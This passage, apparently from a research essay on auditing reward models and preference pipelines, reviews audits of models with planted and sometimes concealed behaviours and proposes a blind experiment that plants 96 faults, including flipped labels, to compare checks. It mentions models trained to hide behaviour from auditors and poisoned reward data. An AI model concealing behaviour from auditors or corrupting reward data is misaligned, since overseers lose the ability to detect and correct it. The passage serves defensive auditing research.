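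All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with the success rates, which an agent could raise by using some of its ten guesses on common faults. The audits are also weak evidence about checks on the reward, because the researchers planted the behaviours by imitation and the investigator saw only a finished model. At most, the results suggest what a developer might miss when comparing checkpoints, and a model that wasn't trained to conceal its behaviour should be easier to audit than these were.

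### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have planted faults across a whole preference pipeline and compared the checks. Zhang, Jia and colleagues came fairly close with their 768 arithmetic runs, but their detector monitored training rather than testing the reward beforehand. *RewardBench 2* describes three reward models trained on flipped labels, which covers only one kind of fault.

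The experiment could start from one small, working pipeline. People who will not run the checks write 96 faults, twelve for each of the eight defect classes. They can take many of them from real cases, including Verma's index of training problems. Some faults affect all the data and others affect a single source. Each faulty copy of the pipeline contains one fault, or in a few cases two. Another 100 copies differ from the original only in their random seeds. Other people then run each check on every copy without knowing which ones are faulty, using thresholds and time limits fixed in advance.

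Ninety-six faults would be enough to compare checks usefully. If one check catches 60% of faults and another catches 80%, and their misses are unrelated, about 84 faulty copies give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Estimates for a single class of fault would still be rough. Checks that rely on reading need many readers, because someone who has found one leak will look for leaks in every later copy.

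Training a small policy on each copy would show which faults do harm, so a check could be penalized less for missing a harmless one. Lyu and colleagues' main runs took 4.8 GPU-hours on average. At that rate, 196 runs would take about 940 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the Olmo run described at the beginning. The results might not apply to large models, and they would cover only faults that somebody thought to plant.

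A developer can try a small version of this right away by swapping the labels of one data source in a copy of the pipeline, refitting the reward model and running the usual checks.
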